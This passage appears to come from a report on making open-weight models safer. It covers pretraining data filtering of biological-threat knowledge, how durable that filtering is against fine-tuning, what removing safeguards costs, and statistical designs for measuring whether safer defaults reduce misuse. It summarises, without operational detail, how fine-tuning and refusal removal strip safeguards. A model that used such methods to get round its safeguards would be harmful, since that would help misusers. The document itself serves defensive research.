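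The defences may still slow down less skilled people, who won't try nine methods. But outsiders need to check what developers claim about these defences. Papers often report that a defence withstands thousands of training steps (small updates to the weights), while *Open Technical Problems* says that independent testers have found the best methods fail after several hundred. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that small models kept more of their refusals when developers combined several safety measures in the training data than when they relied on refusal training alone.

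Deployers can accidentally remove a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for their own task. For a third party, preventing this is a better reason to make safeguards durable than stopping deliberate removal, because these deployers, unlike misusers, have no reason to go back to the original model. A publisher with limited time should therefore test its model against ordinary fine-tuning before it works on defenses against deliberate attacks.

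### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard so far, but only a developer that trains a model from scratch can do it. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

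Their filter had up to two steps. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strict version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and about 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the looser version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored many harmless ones, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. Running this reviewer took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

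The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions relevant to biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training did. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't give the models the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those other safeguards.

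A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a web search. A different safeguard helped with that, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour such as writing abusive messages. A model needs no rare facts to write one, or to write a phishing email, so filtering would do little about the kinds of misuse that a safer version is most likely to prevent.

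OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biological material from the model's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing requests, they found no clear difference in biology ability. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' findings, because they removed as much of a whole subject as they could, whereas halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from.

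In later research, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise filter that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better in larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one did, which makes it less of a concern that a model might need to understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it.

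Developers can also suppress dangerous knowledge during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then periodically used some of them to make the model worse at predicting such text. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed further training on 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's performance on it, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but 2 million tokens is still only a few dozen books' worth of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method that confines dangerous knowledge to parameters the developer can then delete, and found the deletion as hard to undo as strict filtering. A developer could use this method to make two models from one training run and keep the complete one for trusted users.

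Undoing a filter costs little in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that work with protein sequences instead of text. Restoring the knowledge of viruses that their largest model had lost to filtering cost at most about $80 in computing time. They also estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language models would cost less than $100.

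That estimate assumes the person already has suitable text to train on and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text could be the main obstacle. The relatively harmless collection of papers they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and assembling dangerous material would take expertise that most misusers lack. Nobody has measured how good the material would need to be. Filtering probably does more to stop novices than the computing estimate suggests, but it won't stop a group with trained biologists.

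Like other kinds of tamper resistance, filtering training data helps only if misusers can't get an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models in these experiments were much weaker than the best open models of their time. A leading developer could reduce misuse by filtering the training data for its next model, at least until a competitor released an equally capable unfiltered one.

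### A randomised test

A hosting service could test whether a safer version reduces misuse by making it the default for a random half of new accounts and keeping the original model as the default for the rest. Random assignment should put similar numbers of misusers in each half, so any later difference in misuse beyond what chance would produce must come from the default.

The service would then count the accounts in each half that received harmful help from any of its models within, say, 90 days. It should count accounts rather than prompts, since people can reword a refused request. If people can pick the raw model from a menu, anyone who switches to it after a refusal must still be counted in their original half, since leaving them out would make the derivative look better than it is.

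Harmful help is rare, so the test has to be large. Suppose 1.0% of accounts receive it from the raw model and the service wants to detect a fall to 0.8%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). A common rule of thumb gives the number of accounts needed:

**accounts in each half ≈ 16 × m × (1 − m) ÷ d²**

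Here m is the average of the two rates, 0.009, and d is the difference between them, 0.002. The formula gives about 35,700 accounts in each half, or 71,400 in total. (The 16 is rounded, and a more exact calculation gives about 35,000 per half.) With that many accounts, the service would expect about 357 in the raw half and 286 in the other to receive harmful help.

| Rate with the raw model | Rate with the derivative | Accounts needed in each half |
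|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.5% | 4,800 |
| 1.0% | 0.8% | 35,700 |
| 1.0% | 0.9% | 150,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 359,700 |

A medium-sized service could detect a large effect on common misuse. The last row shows why hardly any service could measure the effect on serious crime, which is presumably much rarer than one account in a thousand.

Errors in judging conversations raise the number of accounts needed. If a classifier missed half the cases in both halves, the service would see a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% and would need about 71,700 accounts in each half. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of innocent accounts, the service would need about 55,600. People should therefore check a sample of the classifier's decisions without knowing which model gave the answers. The service should also keep its other protections, such as filters and the rule for closing abusive accounts, the same in both halves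 so that the test measures what the derivative adds to them.

Some people will try to get around their assigned default by opening a second account, which has an even chance of being assigned to the other half. Assigning accounts by payment card or device would catch many of them. One business account may serve many people with similar habits, so the service should assign whole businesses and multiply the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of users per business and r is the correlation between them. With 20 users per business and a correlation of 0.05, the test would need nearly twice as many users.

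The most serious gap is that the service can't track what people do after they leave. Suppose the test finds the expected fall from 1.0% to 0.8%, but 36 of the 35,700 people given the derivative (0.1%) leave after a refusal and misuse a raw model elsewhere. The true rate is then 0.9%, so the actual reduction is half what the test measured.

Thirty-six extra departures would be too few to detect in the service's overall figures. If 30% of new accounts normally go quiet within 90 days, detecting a rise to 30.1% would take about 3.4 million accounts in each half. A better test would compare only accounts that had made at least one harmful request. If there were about 450 of those in each half, 36 extra departures would raise the share that left by eight percentage points. Detecting that rise would take about 560 such accounts in each half, so the test would need to be only slightly larger. The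 comparison is fair because people make their first harmful request before the derivative has refused one. The test wouldn't show whether those who left found help elsewhere, but it would put an upper limit on how many left because of the refusal and then found it.

The test would also measure things deployers care about, such as how many customers complained, cancelled or switched back to the raw model. If few did, other services might be persuaded to change their defaults even if the effect on misuse was modest.

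The result would apply only to people who use the service, and the change would not affect people who run models at home. A fall from 1.0% to 0.8% would be a 20% reduction among accounts that get the safer version by default. If services that made the same change handled a tenth of all misuse attempts, and their users behaved similarly, total assisted attempts would fall by about 2%.

### Weaker ways to measure the effect

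A publisher that can't find a willing hosting service has to use weaker evidence. The easiest option is to compare the raw model's downloads before and after the safer version comes out. A fall proves little by itself, because newer models and automated downloads also affect the count. Comparing the raw model with similar ones that have no safer version helps somewhat. If its downloads fell by 30% while those of similar models fell by 25%, the safer version might account for the remaining five points. But even a fall caused by the safer version wouldn't show that it had affected anyone who misuses the model.

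A group that planned to make safer versions of many models could improve on this by choosing the release order at random. It might release safer versions of ten models immediately and of another ten six months later, then compare the two sets over those six months. With only 20 models, some of which may be downloaded thousands of times more than others, the comparison would detect only a very large effect. It would also measure uptake rather than misuse.

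Repeated scans of exposed servers come closer to measuring actual use. They can show how many computers hold the safer version and whether their owners deleted the raw model or kept both. But they miss most commercial apps and don't record what users ask for. They also depend on the names people give their models, which can be wrong or missing. The publisher could help by adding a watermark, which is a hidden pattern or unusual behaviour that identifies the model, to the weights. *Open Technical Problems* describes several ways to do this, though it is still difficult to make a watermark that is both hard to notice and hard to remove.

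Surveys are the only one of these methods that can follow people from one product to another. A service could estimate w by asking users who were refused whether they then got the same help elsewhere. People won't admit this, so the survey could have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who got help elsewhere. If 65% say "yes", about 50 points come from the coin, and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so w is about 30%.

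With 1,000 respondents, that estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish a return rate of 20% from one of 50%, which would greatly change the estimates for product users. It is too imprecise to measure misuse among all accounts, where the true rate may be 1%. The survey also has to reach people who have closed their accounts, and those who left to plan something serious are the least likely to reply.
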